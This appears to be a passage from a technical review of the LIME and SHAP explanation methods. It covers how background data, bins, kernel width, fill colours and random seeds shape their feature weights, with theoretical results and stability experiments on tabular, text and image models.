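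Using a fixed value also has drawbacks. Zeros suited the four-number sum because Geada and colleagues knew that the model was a sum, and they acknowledge that people usually don't have such knowledge. For the loan applicant, a row of zeros would describe a newborn with no income, and every score would depend on the model's output for that imaginary person.

Even with the same table, the two methods replace a feature's value differently, so their scores can differ. Suppose 40% of earlier applicants rented and 60% owned their homes, and renting lowers the model's output by 0.10 compared with owning, whatever the other features are. When tabular LIME treats "rents" as absent, it always substitutes "owns", so its coefficient is about −0.10. KernelSHAP draws the replacement from the whole background sample, in which 40% also rent, so its score is 0.6 × −0.10 = −0.06.

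Covert and colleagues therefore argue that tabular LIME doesn't fully remove a feature. The replacement depends on the original value, since "not renting" still carries information about renting. Someone who wants to know how renters differ from owners may still prefer LIME's comparison.

### A background as a stated comparison

Supporters of Shapley methods can argue that the background sample is an advantage, because every removal rule compares the input with something and the sample makes that comparison explicit. In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) argue that users should choose the background to fit their question. A bank's analyst may want to know how an applicant differs from the average customer, while the applicant is more likely to ask why the bank refused them but accepted similar people.

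To answer the applicant's question, the researchers used the 100 most similar training cases with the opposite prediction as the background. They compared this with three alternatives: the whole training set, the cases with a different true label, and the cases with a different prediction. The models were ensembles of decision trees trained on two lending datasets and one wine-quality dataset.

The test simulated people who acted on their explanations. Each person changed only the features that scored highest against them, and the researchers measured how many percentiles those features had to move before the decision changed. On all three datasets, with up to 4,000 rejected cases each, the background of similar cases led to the smaller change more often than each alternative did.

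This supports choosing a background to suit a purpose, but the comparison wasn't quite even. Explanations from the new method included a direction of change worked out for each person, such as "increase income", while those from the alternatives gave everyone the same direction for each feature. Some of the improvement may come from the better directions rather than the background. The simulated people also pursued exactly the goal the researchers had designed the method for.

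The idea applies beyond lending. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background rows that resemble the unusual reading being explained, so the scores show what sets that reading apart from others recorded in similar circumstances.

*RelShap* (2026) reports that drawing the background from the training set rather than the full dataset makes a negligible difference when the two have similar distributions, but warns that a skewed or manipulated background can distort explanations substantially. For example, a bank using a linear model could hide the effect of age on the 34-year-old's refusal by choosing background rows with an average age of 34. By the rule for linear models, the score for age would then be zero.

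An outside auditor can check for this only if the bank discloses the background sample. The same is true of the table behind a LIME explanation, where the comparison is easier to overlook. A line such as "28 < age ≤ 39: +0.12" shows the applicant's age range but not which other ages LIME drew, or how often.

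## What mathematical analysis shows about LIME's weights

Tabular LIME draws artificial inputs at random, so a single run can't show how much of an explanation comes from the model, how much from the supplied table and how much from chance. One way to separate them is to calculate the explanation LIME would give with unlimited samples. Chance then has no effect, so if the explanation still changes when the user supplies a different table, the change is due to the table (setting sensitivity).

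Garreau and von Luxburg's *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) analyses a simplified version of tabular LIME for linear models. Their second paper, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), analyses the library's default version and covers many more kinds of model.

The numbers in a LIME explanation are the surrogate's coefficients. Researchers often call them LIME's weights, which helps to distinguish them from the coefficients of a linear black-box model. They are different from the weights that the proximity kernel gives to samples. The ranges into which LIME divides a numerical column are usually called bins.

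### Where the weights settle

The main theorem of *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* concerns models whose outputs stay within fixed limits, as probabilities do. As the number of samples grows, each weight settles on a value that depends only on the model, the bins and the settings. With a very wide kernel, the value for feature j is

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) × (E[f(x) | xⱼ is in the input's bin] − E[f(x)])

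Here x is an artificial input, f(x) is the model's output for it, and p is the number of bins in each column. The first average covers only the artificial inputs whose feature j falls in the same bin as the real input's, and the second covers all artificial inputs.

Suppose the bank's credit model has an output that averages 0.30 for artificial applicants in the 34-year-old's age range and 0.24 for all artificial applicants. With the default of four bins, p/(p − 1) is 4/3, so the weight for age is 4/3 × 0.06 = 0.08. The factor is there because the overall average includes the quarter of artificial applicants who are in that age range. The output averages 0.22 for the other three quarters, and 0.30 − 0.22 is also 0.08. A LIME weight is thus the average output inside the input's bin minus the average output outside it.

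The result is this simple because LIME draws each column independently. Whether an artificial applicant matches the real one on age is unrelated to whether they match on income, so the regression can separate the two effects.

A narrower kernel gives the same comparison, but between weighted averages in which people who resemble the applicant in other columns count for more. At the default width this makes little difference. With 14 columns, each of the other columns matches the applicant in 26% of the weighted sample, compared with 25% if everyone counted equally. The share is also 26% at the theoretical paper's slightly different default width. The wide-kernel formula is therefore usually a good guide to what default tabular LIME reports.

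### One sum, two supplied tables

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient aⱼ and adds up the results. The other features contribute the same average amount inside and outside feature j's bin, so they cancel. This leaves

βⱼ = aⱼ × (mean of the input's bin − mean of the other bins)

The result doesn't depend on the kernel width. LIME's default distance only counts the columns in which a sample falls in a different bin, so a sample one bin away gets the same weight as a sample three bins away, and changing the width doesn't change the average over the other bins.

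The four-number sum used earlier for Shapley values, f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, illustrates this. All its coefficients are 1, and the input is again (1, 2, 3, 4). If the supplied data is spread evenly from 0 to 10, the four bins are 2.5 wide and have means of 1.25, 3.75, 6.25 and 8.75. If it is spread evenly from 0 to 5, the bins are half as wide.

| Number in the input | LIME weight, data from 0 to 10 | LIME weight, data from 0 to 5 |
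|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 − 6.25 = −5.00 | 0.625 − 3.125 = −2.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 − 6.25 = −5.00 | 1.875 − 2.708 = −0.83 |
| 3 | 3.75 − 5.42 = −1.67 | 3.125 − 2.292 = +0.83 |
| 4 | 3.75 − 5.42 = −1.67 | 4.375 − 1.875 = +2.50 |

The model and the input are the same in both columns, but the weights for 3 and 4 change sign. The number 4 is below average in the first table and above average in the second.

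These are the values for unlimited samples, but 5,000 samples give values close to them. With data from 0 to 10, random sampling typically puts each weight about 0.14 away from its limit, and the library's ridge penalty shrinks it by about 0.2%. Neither effect is large enough to change −1.67 to +2.50. Tabular LIME's weights depend on the supplied data however many samples it draws, just as the Shapley values for the same sum depend on the background.

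The limit doesn't depend on individual rows, however. For a linear model, it uses only the bin averages from the table. *Explaining the Explainer* gives an algorithm that takes only a mean and a variance, and notes that the data used to train the model is rarely available.

The signs in the table also conflict with a common way of reading LIME. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 papers that used LIME or SHAP, mostly in business research. They report that researchers typically take a positive LIME weight to mean that increasing the feature would raise the model's prediction near that case. In the four-number sum, increasing any number raises the output, yet with data from 0 to 10 all four weights are negative. The weight of −5 for the number 1 correctly indicates that values between 0 and 2.5 lead to lower outputs than larger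 values do, but it doesn't show what would happen if the 1 became a 2.

Turning off the bins removes this conflict for linear models. Wang and colleagues prove that LIME without bins recovers a linear model's coefficients as the number of samples grows, so all four numbers would get the same positive weight, whichever of the two tables the user supplied.

### Same bins, same explanation

In the default version, the input being explained affects the limiting weights only through the bins its values fall in, so two inputs that share every bin get the same explanation in the limit. With data from 0 to 10, the inputs (0.1, 0.1, 2.6, 2.6) and (2.4, 2.4, 4.9, 4.9) get the same limiting weights as (1, 2, 3, 4), although their sums are 5.4 and 14.6.

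The surrogate outputs 10 for all three inputs because it adds up the averages of their bins. It matches the model on (1, 2, 3, 4) only by coincidence. Its errors on the other two inputs would remain even with infinitely many samples. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the surrogate in their simplified version of LIME also generally differs from the model at the input being explained.

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) observed the same problem in experiments comparing LIME with their own methods, which force the surrogate to match the model at the explained input. LIME's surrogate systematically failed to match the model there. It sometimes had a smaller average error across the samples than their methods did, which they attribute to LIME not having to match the model at that input.

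One advantage of sharing explanations within a bin is that a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the explanation. But the explanation can change abruptly when the input crosses a bin boundary. If the second number in the sum rises from 2.4 to 2.6, the model's output rises by 0.2, while the LIME weight jumps from −5 to −1.67.

### Correlated and unused features

Because LIME draws columns independently, it ignores any correlation between them. In a table where income rises with age, LIME gives high incomes to 20-year-olds as often as to 50-year-olds. The training data may contain no such people, but the model's outputs for them still count fully in the averages. *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists this among LIME's limitations and warns that it can lead to inconsistent explanations.

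Drawing features independently also has a benefit. If a model doesn't use a feature, the model's average output is the same inside and outside the input's bin for that feature, so the feature's weight is zero in the limit, even if it is strongly correlated with a feature the model does use. For example, if a bank's model uses income but not postcode, postcode would get a weight near zero even if rich and poor applicants live in different places.

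A weight that differs from zero by more than chance could produce shows that the model uses the feature. But a feature that the model uses can also get a weight of zero.

### Five bins instead of four

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* shows that changing the number of bins from four to five can reduce every weight in an explanation to zero. The four-number sum illustrates this for the input (5.5, 5.5, 5.5, 5.5) and data from 0 to 10. With four bins, 5.5 is in the bin from 5 to 7.5, which has a mean of 6.25. The other bins have a mean of 4.58, so every weight is the difference, +1.67. With five bins, 5.5 is in the bin from 4 to 6. That bin has a mean of 5, as do the other four combined, so every weight is zero.

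The model still uses all four numbers equally. For a linear model, this cancellation happens when the number of bins is odd, the values in each column are symmetric around their average, and the input is in the middle bin of every column. An applicant with a typical age, income and debts is therefore the most likely to get an explanation with weights near zero, and extra samples would only bring those weights closer to zero.

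### Decision trees

The outputs of decision trees and random forests jump at thresholds that rarely match the edges of LIME's bins. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, LIME's explanations of these models therefore contain artefacts that can mislead.

A tree with a single threshold is enough to produce a weight with the wrong sign. Suppose the tree outputs 1 if a number is above 2 and 0 otherwise, and the supplied data runs evenly from 0 to 10. For an input of 2.4, the output is 1 because 2.4 is above 2. But 2.4 shares its bin with everything from 0 to 2.5. Only about 12% of the values that LIME draws in that bin are above 2, while all the values in the other bins are. The weight is therefore about 0.12 − 1 = −0.88, which means LIME reports that the number counts strongly against an output it caused.

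*Regional Explanations* describes a related failure. When a model followed different rules in different regions of the data, LIME had difficulty finding the variables that mattered in the region around the input.

### When kernel width switches a feature off

One often-repeated criticism of LIME is based on the simplified version in *Explaining the Explainer* and doesn't directly apply to the library. The simplified version draws every column from a bell curve with the same spread and has no ridge penalty. More importantly, it measures distance using the actual values, so an artificial applicant aged 60 is further from a 34-year-old than one aged 45 is. The library's default treats both applicants alike if their ages fall outside the 34-year-old's bin.

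The researchers tested a model with ten features that used only two of them, f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂. With a kernel width of 1 and 10,000 samples per run, the weights were close to the predicted values of 11.4 and −4.1, and the eight unused features had weights near zero. The model relies equally on x₁ and x₂, so even here the sizes of the weights are a poor guide to importance. When they reduced the width to 0.53, the weight for x₂ disappeared but the weight for x₁ remained, so the kernel wasn't simply too narrow for LIME to work.

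The kernel gives more weight to samples near the input. In each column, the centre of the weighted samples therefore lies somewhere between the column's mean μ and the input's value ξ. A narrow kernel moves the centre towards ξ, and a wide one leaves it near μ. If the centre falls exactly on the midpoint m of the input's bin, the weighted averages inside and outside the bin are equal and the feature's weight is zero. For a column with standard deviation σ, this happens at the width ν for which

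ν² = σ² × (ξ − m)/(m − μ)

For example, if a column has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its third bin runs from 0 to 0.67. For an input of 0.43, just past the bin's midpoint, a kernel width of about 0.52 removes the feature from the explanation. Such a width exists only when the midpoint lies between the column's mean and the input.

In LIME's default version, the kernel width doesn't affect the limits of the weights for a linear model, so changing the width can't reverse their signs. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* found that, for some other models, changing the width in the same version does reverse the sign of a weight.

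### Weights for words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derived the corresponding limit for text. Their outline of the method begins with a collection of documents, but a user who can query the black-box model doesn't need the collection. The model uses it to turn words into TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the collection.

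With a long text and a wide kernel, a word's weight is roughly proportional to the difference between the model's average output when that word is present and the typical average when another word is present. If the model outputs 1 whenever a review contains "food" and 0 otherwise, "food" gets a weight of 1 and every other word gets 0.

A slightly harder test used a model that outputs 1 if the review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review and a wide kernel, the theory gives "food" a weight of about 0.7 and the other two words about 0.2 each. That seems reasonable, since "food" alone makes the model output 1, while the other two words must appear together. Default LIME, run 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, gave high weights to these three words and weights near zero to the rest.

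For a linear model of TF-IDF scores, LIME's weight for a word is about 1.36 times the word's coefficient times its score. The factor is above 1 because the scores are rescaled for each text, so deleting some words raises the scores of the rest. The theory assumed a very wide kernel, but the weights from 100 runs at the default width on a text of 29 distinct words matched it closely.

But kernel width can matter for text. In one example, the weight of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2 (the default on this scale is 0.25). Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

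*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applied the same theory to a model with attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word influences a language model's output. The predicted weights again matched those of default LIME very closely. In this model, a placeholder for an unknown word replaces each removed word. A word gets a weight near zero if it contributes about as much to the output as the placeholder does, so the explanation depends on this reference value even though it needs no training data.

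### Weights for image patches

For images, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, found that with a wide kernel the weight of patch j is

βⱼ = 2 × (E[f(x) | patch j is visible] − E[f(x)])

This is the formula for tabular data with p = 2, because a patch has two equally likely states, visible and hidden. The weight is again a difference between two averages, one for each state.

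The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits, using a model that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a certain shape is bright. If one patch contains the whole shape, that patch gets a weight of 1 and the others get 0. If the shape spans several patches, each gets the same weight: about 0.5 for two patches, 0.25 for three and 0.125 for four. This is true even if one patch contains only a sliver of the shape, so the way LIME divides the image can halve the weight of a patch that contains nearly all of the shape.

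For a linear model, the weight of a patch is

βⱼ = Σ λᵤ (ξᵤ − rᵤ)

The sum covers the pixels u in the patch, where λᵤ is the model's coefficient for pixel u, ξᵤ is the pixel's value and rᵤ is its replacement value. As with tables, the kernel width has no effect.

The colour used to fill hidden patches has a large effect on LIME's weights. For a model that measures an image's total brightness, with all coefficients equal, turning hidden patches black gives each patch a weight proportional to its brightness. The library's default is to fill each patch with its own average colour, which leaves the total brightness unchanged, so every patch gets a weight of zero. Neither calculation uses training images, but the fill colour determines whether LIME gives an explanation for this model.

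### A resemblance to integrated gradients

The formula for linear models led Garreau and Mardaoui to a connection with integrated gradients, an explanation method that needs access to the inside of the model. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one pixel changes. Integrated gradients follows a straight path from a reference image to the original, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies this average by the pixel's total change:

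IGᵤ = (ξᵤ − rᵤ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵤ (r + t(ξ − r)) dt

In a linear model the gradient is λᵤ everywhere, so the integrated gradients in a patch add up to exactly its LIME weight. For a neural network the two can differ, so the researchers measured how much the methods' top patches overlap. They took the five patches with the highest positive scores from each method and divided the number in both lists by the number in at least one. They did this for 1,000 small images with four simple networks, and for 1,000 larger photographs with three well-known ones.

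| Network | Layers | Images | Average overlap of top five patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 1 | Small | 0.99 |
| Convolutional network | 4 | Small | 0.81 |
| Convolutional network | 8 | Small | 0.75 |
| Convolutional network | 12 | Small | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | 88 | Large | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | 121 | Large | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | 159 | Large | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share two or three of their five patches. Picking five patches at random would give about 0.05. The agreement was weaker for the deeper networks, but these were also used on different images, so depth may not be the only cause. The scores differed considerably even where the methods chose the same patches.

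The connection requires a model whose output changes smoothly. A random forest's output is flat between its thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and integrated gradients gives every patch a score of zero. LIME can still produce an explanation, because it compares outputs at points far apart. The overlap also isn't evidence that either method is right, since the researchers did not test whether the network relied on those patches.

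### How many samples the proofs require

Each of these analyses gives a sample size that guarantees the weights will be close to their limits. For default tabular LIME, this size grows with the seventh power of the number of features and the eighth power of the number of bins. Doubling the number of features multiplies it by 128, and going from four bins to five multiplies it by about six. With four features and four bins, the product of these two factors alone is more than a billion. Yet for the four-number sum, 5,000 samples typically bring the weights within about 0.14 of their limits.

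The guarantee for text is even less practical. The number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and includes a factor of e^(10/ν²), which is more than 10⁶⁹ at the default width. For images, the corresponding factor is e^(4/ν²), or more than 10²⁷. Yet the experiments agreed well with the theory at the library's defaults of 5,000 samples for text and 1,000 for images. Garreau and von Luxburg also found good agreement with 1,000 samples per run for a linear model of Boston house prices with 13 features.

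The proofs give a number of samples that is enough, but LIME may need fewer. They have to cover the worst possible model and they combine several cautious estimates, so they can't be used to determine whether 5,000 samples are enough for a particular model. They are more useful for showing how quickly the error falls as samples are added. In the simplified version, the bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples.

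### What the proofs leave out

The theory assumes that LIME fits all the features, whereas the library selects ten by default and then fits those again. The second fit matters little for tables, because the columns are independent in LIME's samples and dropping one doesn't change the limits of the other weights. Words in a text are not independent, because a sample that has lost most of its words is likely to be missing any particular one. Dropping some words from the fit can therefore change the weights of the rest. The theory also doesn't cover the selection itself, and two runs may select different features when several have similar weights.

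It also assumes that the input lies within the bins. Suppose the oldest person in the supplied table is 70 and the applicant is 95. The library puts the applicant in the top age range but draws no artificial applicants over 70. The weight for age then describes how the model treats people between, say, 52 and 70, and the model may treat a 95-year-old quite differently.

Finally, the analyses ignore the ridge penalty or treat it as negligible. This is reasonable at the default settings but not with a very narrow kernel. In a table with ten columns, the default width is 2.37. If a user reduced it to 0.2 to make the explanation more local, each column in a different bin would multiply a sample's weight by about four millionths. A typical artificial person differs in seven or eight columns, so its weight would be almost zero and the penalty would dominate the fit. LIME would then report weights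 close to zero for every feature, even those the prediction depends on.

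## Experiments that repeat LIME with nothing changed

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" based on an argument about proximity weights, not a measurement. But as the kernel discounts more samples, fewer are left to determine the surrogate, which makes the fit noisier. Other researchers have since measured the noise by running LIME many times on the same model and input with the same settings.

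### Breast tumours and sepsis

In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest of 500 trees to tell malignant breast tumours from benign ones, using 569 cases with 30 measurements each. It classified about 95% of the held-back cases correctly. They then ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case, with 1,000 perturbed samples and five features per explanation. Only three features appeared in all 100 explanations, and their order varied.

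The researchers measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that appear in both explanations divided by the number that appear in at least one. Identical lists of features score 1, and two lists of five that share four features score 4/6, or 0.67. The table gives averages over all pairs among 20 runs.

| Model explained | Top feature | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
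| Tumours, random forest, one case | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Tumours, random forest, average of 50 cases | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Tumours, support-vector machine, one case | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Sepsis, neural network, average of 50 patients | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

In the first row, the same two features always ranked in the top two, so the score of 0.61 means that one came first in 15 runs and the other in five. This case was less stable than most, since the average score over 50 cases was much higher.

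The sepsis model predicts a dangerous reaction to infection from 25 hospital measurements at 24 points in time, which makes 600 features. A thousand samples are very few for choosing among that many. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, because the index counts a patient's temperature in two neighbouring hours as separate features.

All these runs used 1,000 samples, while LIME's default for tables is 5,000. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, as the theory suggests, the default would cut the noise by more than half.

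### Agreement on features and on weights

The Jaccard index ignores the weights, so two explanations can score 1 even if they give "age" very different weights. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two separate scores, each ranging from 0 to 100.

The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures whether the runs choose the same features. For each pair of runs, it divides the number of features they share by the number in each explanation, then averages the results over all pairs.

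The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) measures whether the runs give a feature the same weight. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for each weight from the errors in that run's regression. For each feature, it finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages these shares over the features.

Suppose LIME explains the loan applicant's refusal four times and reports two features each time. These made-up intervals show how the scores work.

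| Run | Age | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.09 | Not chosen |
| 2 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.11 | Not chosen |
| 3 | 0.12 to 0.16 | Not chosen | −0.10 to −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.15 to 0.19 | Not chosen | −0.08 to −0.04 |

Four runs make six pairs. Runs 1 and 2 share both features, as do runs 3 and 4, and the other four pairs share only age. The VSI is (1 + 1 + 4 × 0.5)/6 = 0.67, or 67. For age, five of the six pairs of intervals overlap. Income and debt each have one pair of intervals, and both pairs overlap. The CSI is (0.83 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.94, or 94. The weights are steady across runs, but LIME selects income alongside age in some runs and debt in others.

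Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a credit-risk model with 20 features, trained on loan data from Italian financial institutions. They explained one reliable customer's score ten times, using seven features per explanation. With well-chosen settings, both indices were high, and the main reasons given for the score made financial sense: a good credit-bureau score and no months with missed payments in the past year. With a poorly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, each run gave a different formula, and the indices reflected this instability.

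Choosing seven of the 20 features at random would give a VSI of about 35, so the baseline here is 35 rather than zero. The CSI can be high even when the weights vary a lot between runs. Using fewer samples makes the weights vary more, but it also widens the intervals around them. If the intervals are accurate, two of them fail to overlap less than 1% of the time, whether LIME uses 500 samples or 50,000.

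### Repeated runs on tables in 2026

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, examined how far down LIME's ranking of features the order can be trusted. They took 50 rows from each of four tables, about diabetes, heart disease, mobile phones and customers who leave a company, and ran LIME 50 times on every row. They treated the order of two features as reliable only if the distributions of their 50 scores barely overlapped, and rated each explanation by how many of its top features passed this test.

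For a random forest, LIME's order beat random scores in most rows, but random scores did at least as well in 18% of the customer rows, 10% of the diabetes rows, 20% of the heart-disease rows and none of the phone rows.

SHAP did at least as well as LIME in every customer and diabetes row, in 74% of the heart-disease rows and in 96% of the phone rows. Its scores hardly changed between runs on the customer and diabetes tables. However, the experiment did not vary the background sample, and Hwang and colleagues found that changing it can reorder the top features.

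A list of features can also vary less between runs than the order of the features in it. On the customer table, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of rows, but the top four were clearly separated in only about 30%, presumably because the fourth and fifth features were often nearly tied.

LIME seems to be less stable on longer inputs. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) used the VSI to measure LIME's stability on models that make predictions about business processes from a trace, the record of steps in a case. Stability depended heavily on the type of model, and its correlation with average trace length was −0.66 for a neural network and −0.16 for a model made of decision trees.

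### Where the randomness enters

Most of the noise comes from LIME's random draws of which words to delete, which patches to hide, or which artificial people to generate. Tables add a second source, because the model scores the exact number LIME draws within a bin, while the surrogate is only given whether that bin matches the input's. For the four-number sum with data from 0 to 10, about a tenth of the variance in LIME's weights comes from where the numbers fall within their bins, and the rest comes from which bins LIME draws. For the tree that outputs 1 above a threshold of 2, all the noise comes from draws within the input's bin, since every value outside it gives the same output.

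Feature selection can turn a small amount of noise into a visible change in the explanation. Zhou and colleagues show this with the formula x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. They drew 1,000 random values for each feature and had Lasso choose the features in order. At each step, Lasso picks the feature that correlates best with the part of the output that is still unexplained, and it estimates those correlations from the samples. It should choose x₂ second, but in roughly 20% of runs it chose x₃ instead.

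They also ran LIME 20 times on a known formula with two pairs of features. Within each pair, the slopes at the input differed by about 4%. Their published scores imply that LIME chose the same feature in 17 of the 20 runs for one pair, and chose each feature about equally often for the other. The rest of the selection was the same in every run. Someone who saw only the ranked feature names might conclude that LIME's explanation of the model had changed, even though the weights barely differed between runs.

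For images, the division into patches can vary too. By default, LIME makes the patches with quickshift, as Garreau and Mardaoui note, and quickshift takes its own random seed. If the patches change, two explanations don't have the same features. Experiments on images often fix this seed to measure only the later steps, so they may understate the variation an ordinary user sees.

### When the kernel discards almost every sample

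*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) found much worse instability for images. The paper explained a neural network's predictions for 100 photographs, using ten random seeds for each and the same patches every time. With a kernel width of 0.25 and more than 2,000 samples, the Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4. For one photograph, the index for two seeds was still below 0.4 with 16,384 samples.

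They trace this to the sample weights. Their version of LIME gives a sample with k hidden patches a weight of exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, each hidden patch divides the weight by about nine million, and a typical sample has about half its patches hidden. The table shows the result for a photograph with 20 patches. The last column gives the weights under the Python library's default distance, which is cosine rather than straight-line.

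| Patches hidden | Share of samples | Weight in Tan and colleagues' version | Weight with the library's default distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.002% | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 10⁻³⁵ | 0.87 |
| 10 | 17.6% | 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.50 |

If each run used 1,000 samples, only about one run in 50 would include a randomly drawn sample with fewer than two hidden patches. In a typical run, the least altered sample has three or four hidden patches, and its weight is millions of times that of any sample with one more hidden patch. The patches hidden in that sample, or in a few like it, largely determine the ranking. A different seed produces a different least altered sample, which changes the explanation. Even the least altered sample has a tiny weight, so the ridge penalty pushes all the coefficients towards zero.

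Tan and colleagues tested this account by removing the kernel, so that every sample had equal weight. LIME became more stable at narrow kernel widths, the opposite of what one would expect from the 2016 argument about proximity weights. Removing only the ridge penalty helped less. At a width of 5, neither change made much difference.

The account is convincing for a narrow kernel, but it doesn't describe the library's default settings. Tan and colleagues kept the default width of 0.25 but chose straight-line distance instead of the default. With the default distance, hundreds of samples keep enough weight to contribute to the fit (last column).

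A more recent experiment did use the defaults, and LIME was much steadier. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 photographs, keeping the patches fixed. For the ten most influential patches, the average Kendall's W was 0.889, where 0 means the rankings don't agree and 1 means they are identical. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because they used different neural networks and different measures of agreement. Kendall's W compares the order of ten fixed patches, while the Jaccard index measures whether each run picks the same 20. Still, the difference is in the direction expected from the sample weights.

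The number of patches matters as well. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) repeated LIME on scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and measured the rank correlation between runs, where 1 means the patches were ranked in the same order. The average was 0.43 with quickshift, 0.79 with SLIC (another common method for dividing images) and 0.975 with a plain grid of 16 cells. They used no ridge penalty, so that can't be the cause of quickshift's low score. Quickshift breaks a page of text into many small, irregular pieces, so LIME must estimate more weights from the same number of samples. When they combined blocks of text with a grid, making the grid finer lowered the correlation from 0.84 to 0.62.

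### How far more samples help

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how the sample count affects explanations of unaltered texts. They used three language models and three collections of texts, and compared explanations made from 1,000 to 7,000 samples with one made from 5,000. The average similarity was 82% and 84% for two of the collections, and 71.5% for film reviews from IMDb. Similarity was lower for longer texts.

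Adding samples made less difference as the sample count rose. For the film reviews, small changes in the count produced very different explanations below about 4,000 samples, but the results were more stable above that. These comparisons are not pure repeats, because the sample count changed, and the explanation from 5,000 samples is itself noisy. But they suggest that some reported instability comes from using too few samples. Burger and colleagues argue that an earlier experiment with only 500 samples greatly overestimated the instability.

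The closer two features' coefficients are, the more samples LIME needs to rank them reliably. In the example with coefficients of 0.75 and 0.7, LIME's default of 5,000 samples would cut the share of wrong orders from 20% to about 3%, if the estimates are normally distributed. If both coefficients were 0.75, both orders would be equally likely with any number of samples, and it would be sensible to conclude that the two features matter equally.

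When Zhou and colleagues let the number of samples grow as needed, up to 100,000, agreement on the top five features in the sepsis data rose from 0.34 to 0.99. In the tumour data, with a limit of 10,000, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. In the single tumour case, the remaining disagreement was over two features with nearly equal effects.

### Why a fixed seed is not enough

A fixed random seed makes an explanation repeatable, which is useful for checking someone else's work or finding a bug. It doesn't reduce the sampling error, because an unseeded run could have drawn the same samples.

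In the tumour case, one feature came first in 15 runs and another in five. Fixing the seed would give the same order every time, so the user would have no sign that the order was in doubt. About one seed in four would give the less common order. A bank could try several seeds and keep the one whose explanation left out an embarrassing feature.

Conti and colleagues point out that a method whose scores settle on arbitrary constants can be perfectly stable by their own measure. Steady explanations can also come from a poor surrogate. For the scanned documents, the grid of 16 cells gave almost the same ranking in every run, but the surrogate explained only about half of the variation in the model's outputs.

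A fixed seed can cause another problem when LIME explains many rows of a table, because new explainers with the same seed all use the same artificial people. If those people happen to include too many high scorers in one income range, the explanations for all applicants in that range are skewed in the same way. Averaging the explanations over many applicants wouldn't remove this error, whereas it would if each applicant had a separate random draw.

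Running LIME with several seeds shows how much the weights vary. The average of ten runs is usually about as precise as one run with ten times as many samples. Recording the seeds lets someone else reproduce all ten runs.

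## Experiments that change LIME's settings or its input

If a fixed seed makes two runs hide the same patches or generate the same artificial people, any difference between their explanations comes from the setting that the researcher changed. Only some experiments on LIME's settings hold these random draws fixed, so the results of the others mix the effect of the setting with variation between runs.

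### The colour of a hidden patch

Tan and colleagues tried six fills for hidden patches: black, white, red, blue, yellow and the patch's own average colour (the default). They again measured agreement with the Jaccard index. For the most influential patch, two explanations score 1 if they pick the same patch and 0 if they don't, so the average is the share of pairs that agree. This average stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples, so more than 30% of pairs disagreed on the top patch.

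Random draws may have caused some of this disagreement, since the same researchers found an index of only about 0.4 for the top 20 patches when they changed nothing but the seed. An example in *LIMEtree* (2020) avoids this problem by explaining a photograph of a husky twice with the same random selections of hidden patches. The patches were filled with average colours the first time and black the second, and the explanations still differed.

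Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, show that the fill can have a large effect. Their classifier gave a photograph of a husky an 83% probability of being an "Eskimo dog". When they hid every patch but one, the probability was 77% with average colours and 9% with black. Average colours leave many outlines visible, so the classifier could still recognize the dog. If a linear surrogate matched the classifier on both the full photograph and the mostly hidden one, its weights for the hidden patches would have to add up to 0.06 with average colours and 0.74 with black.

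In a much larger test, *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) ran LIME on 10,000 photographs with eight fill colours and compared the top patches for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, the lists agreed only slightly more than random lists would. This may overstate the effect of colour, because LIME had to estimate weights for 196 square patches from only 1,000 samples.

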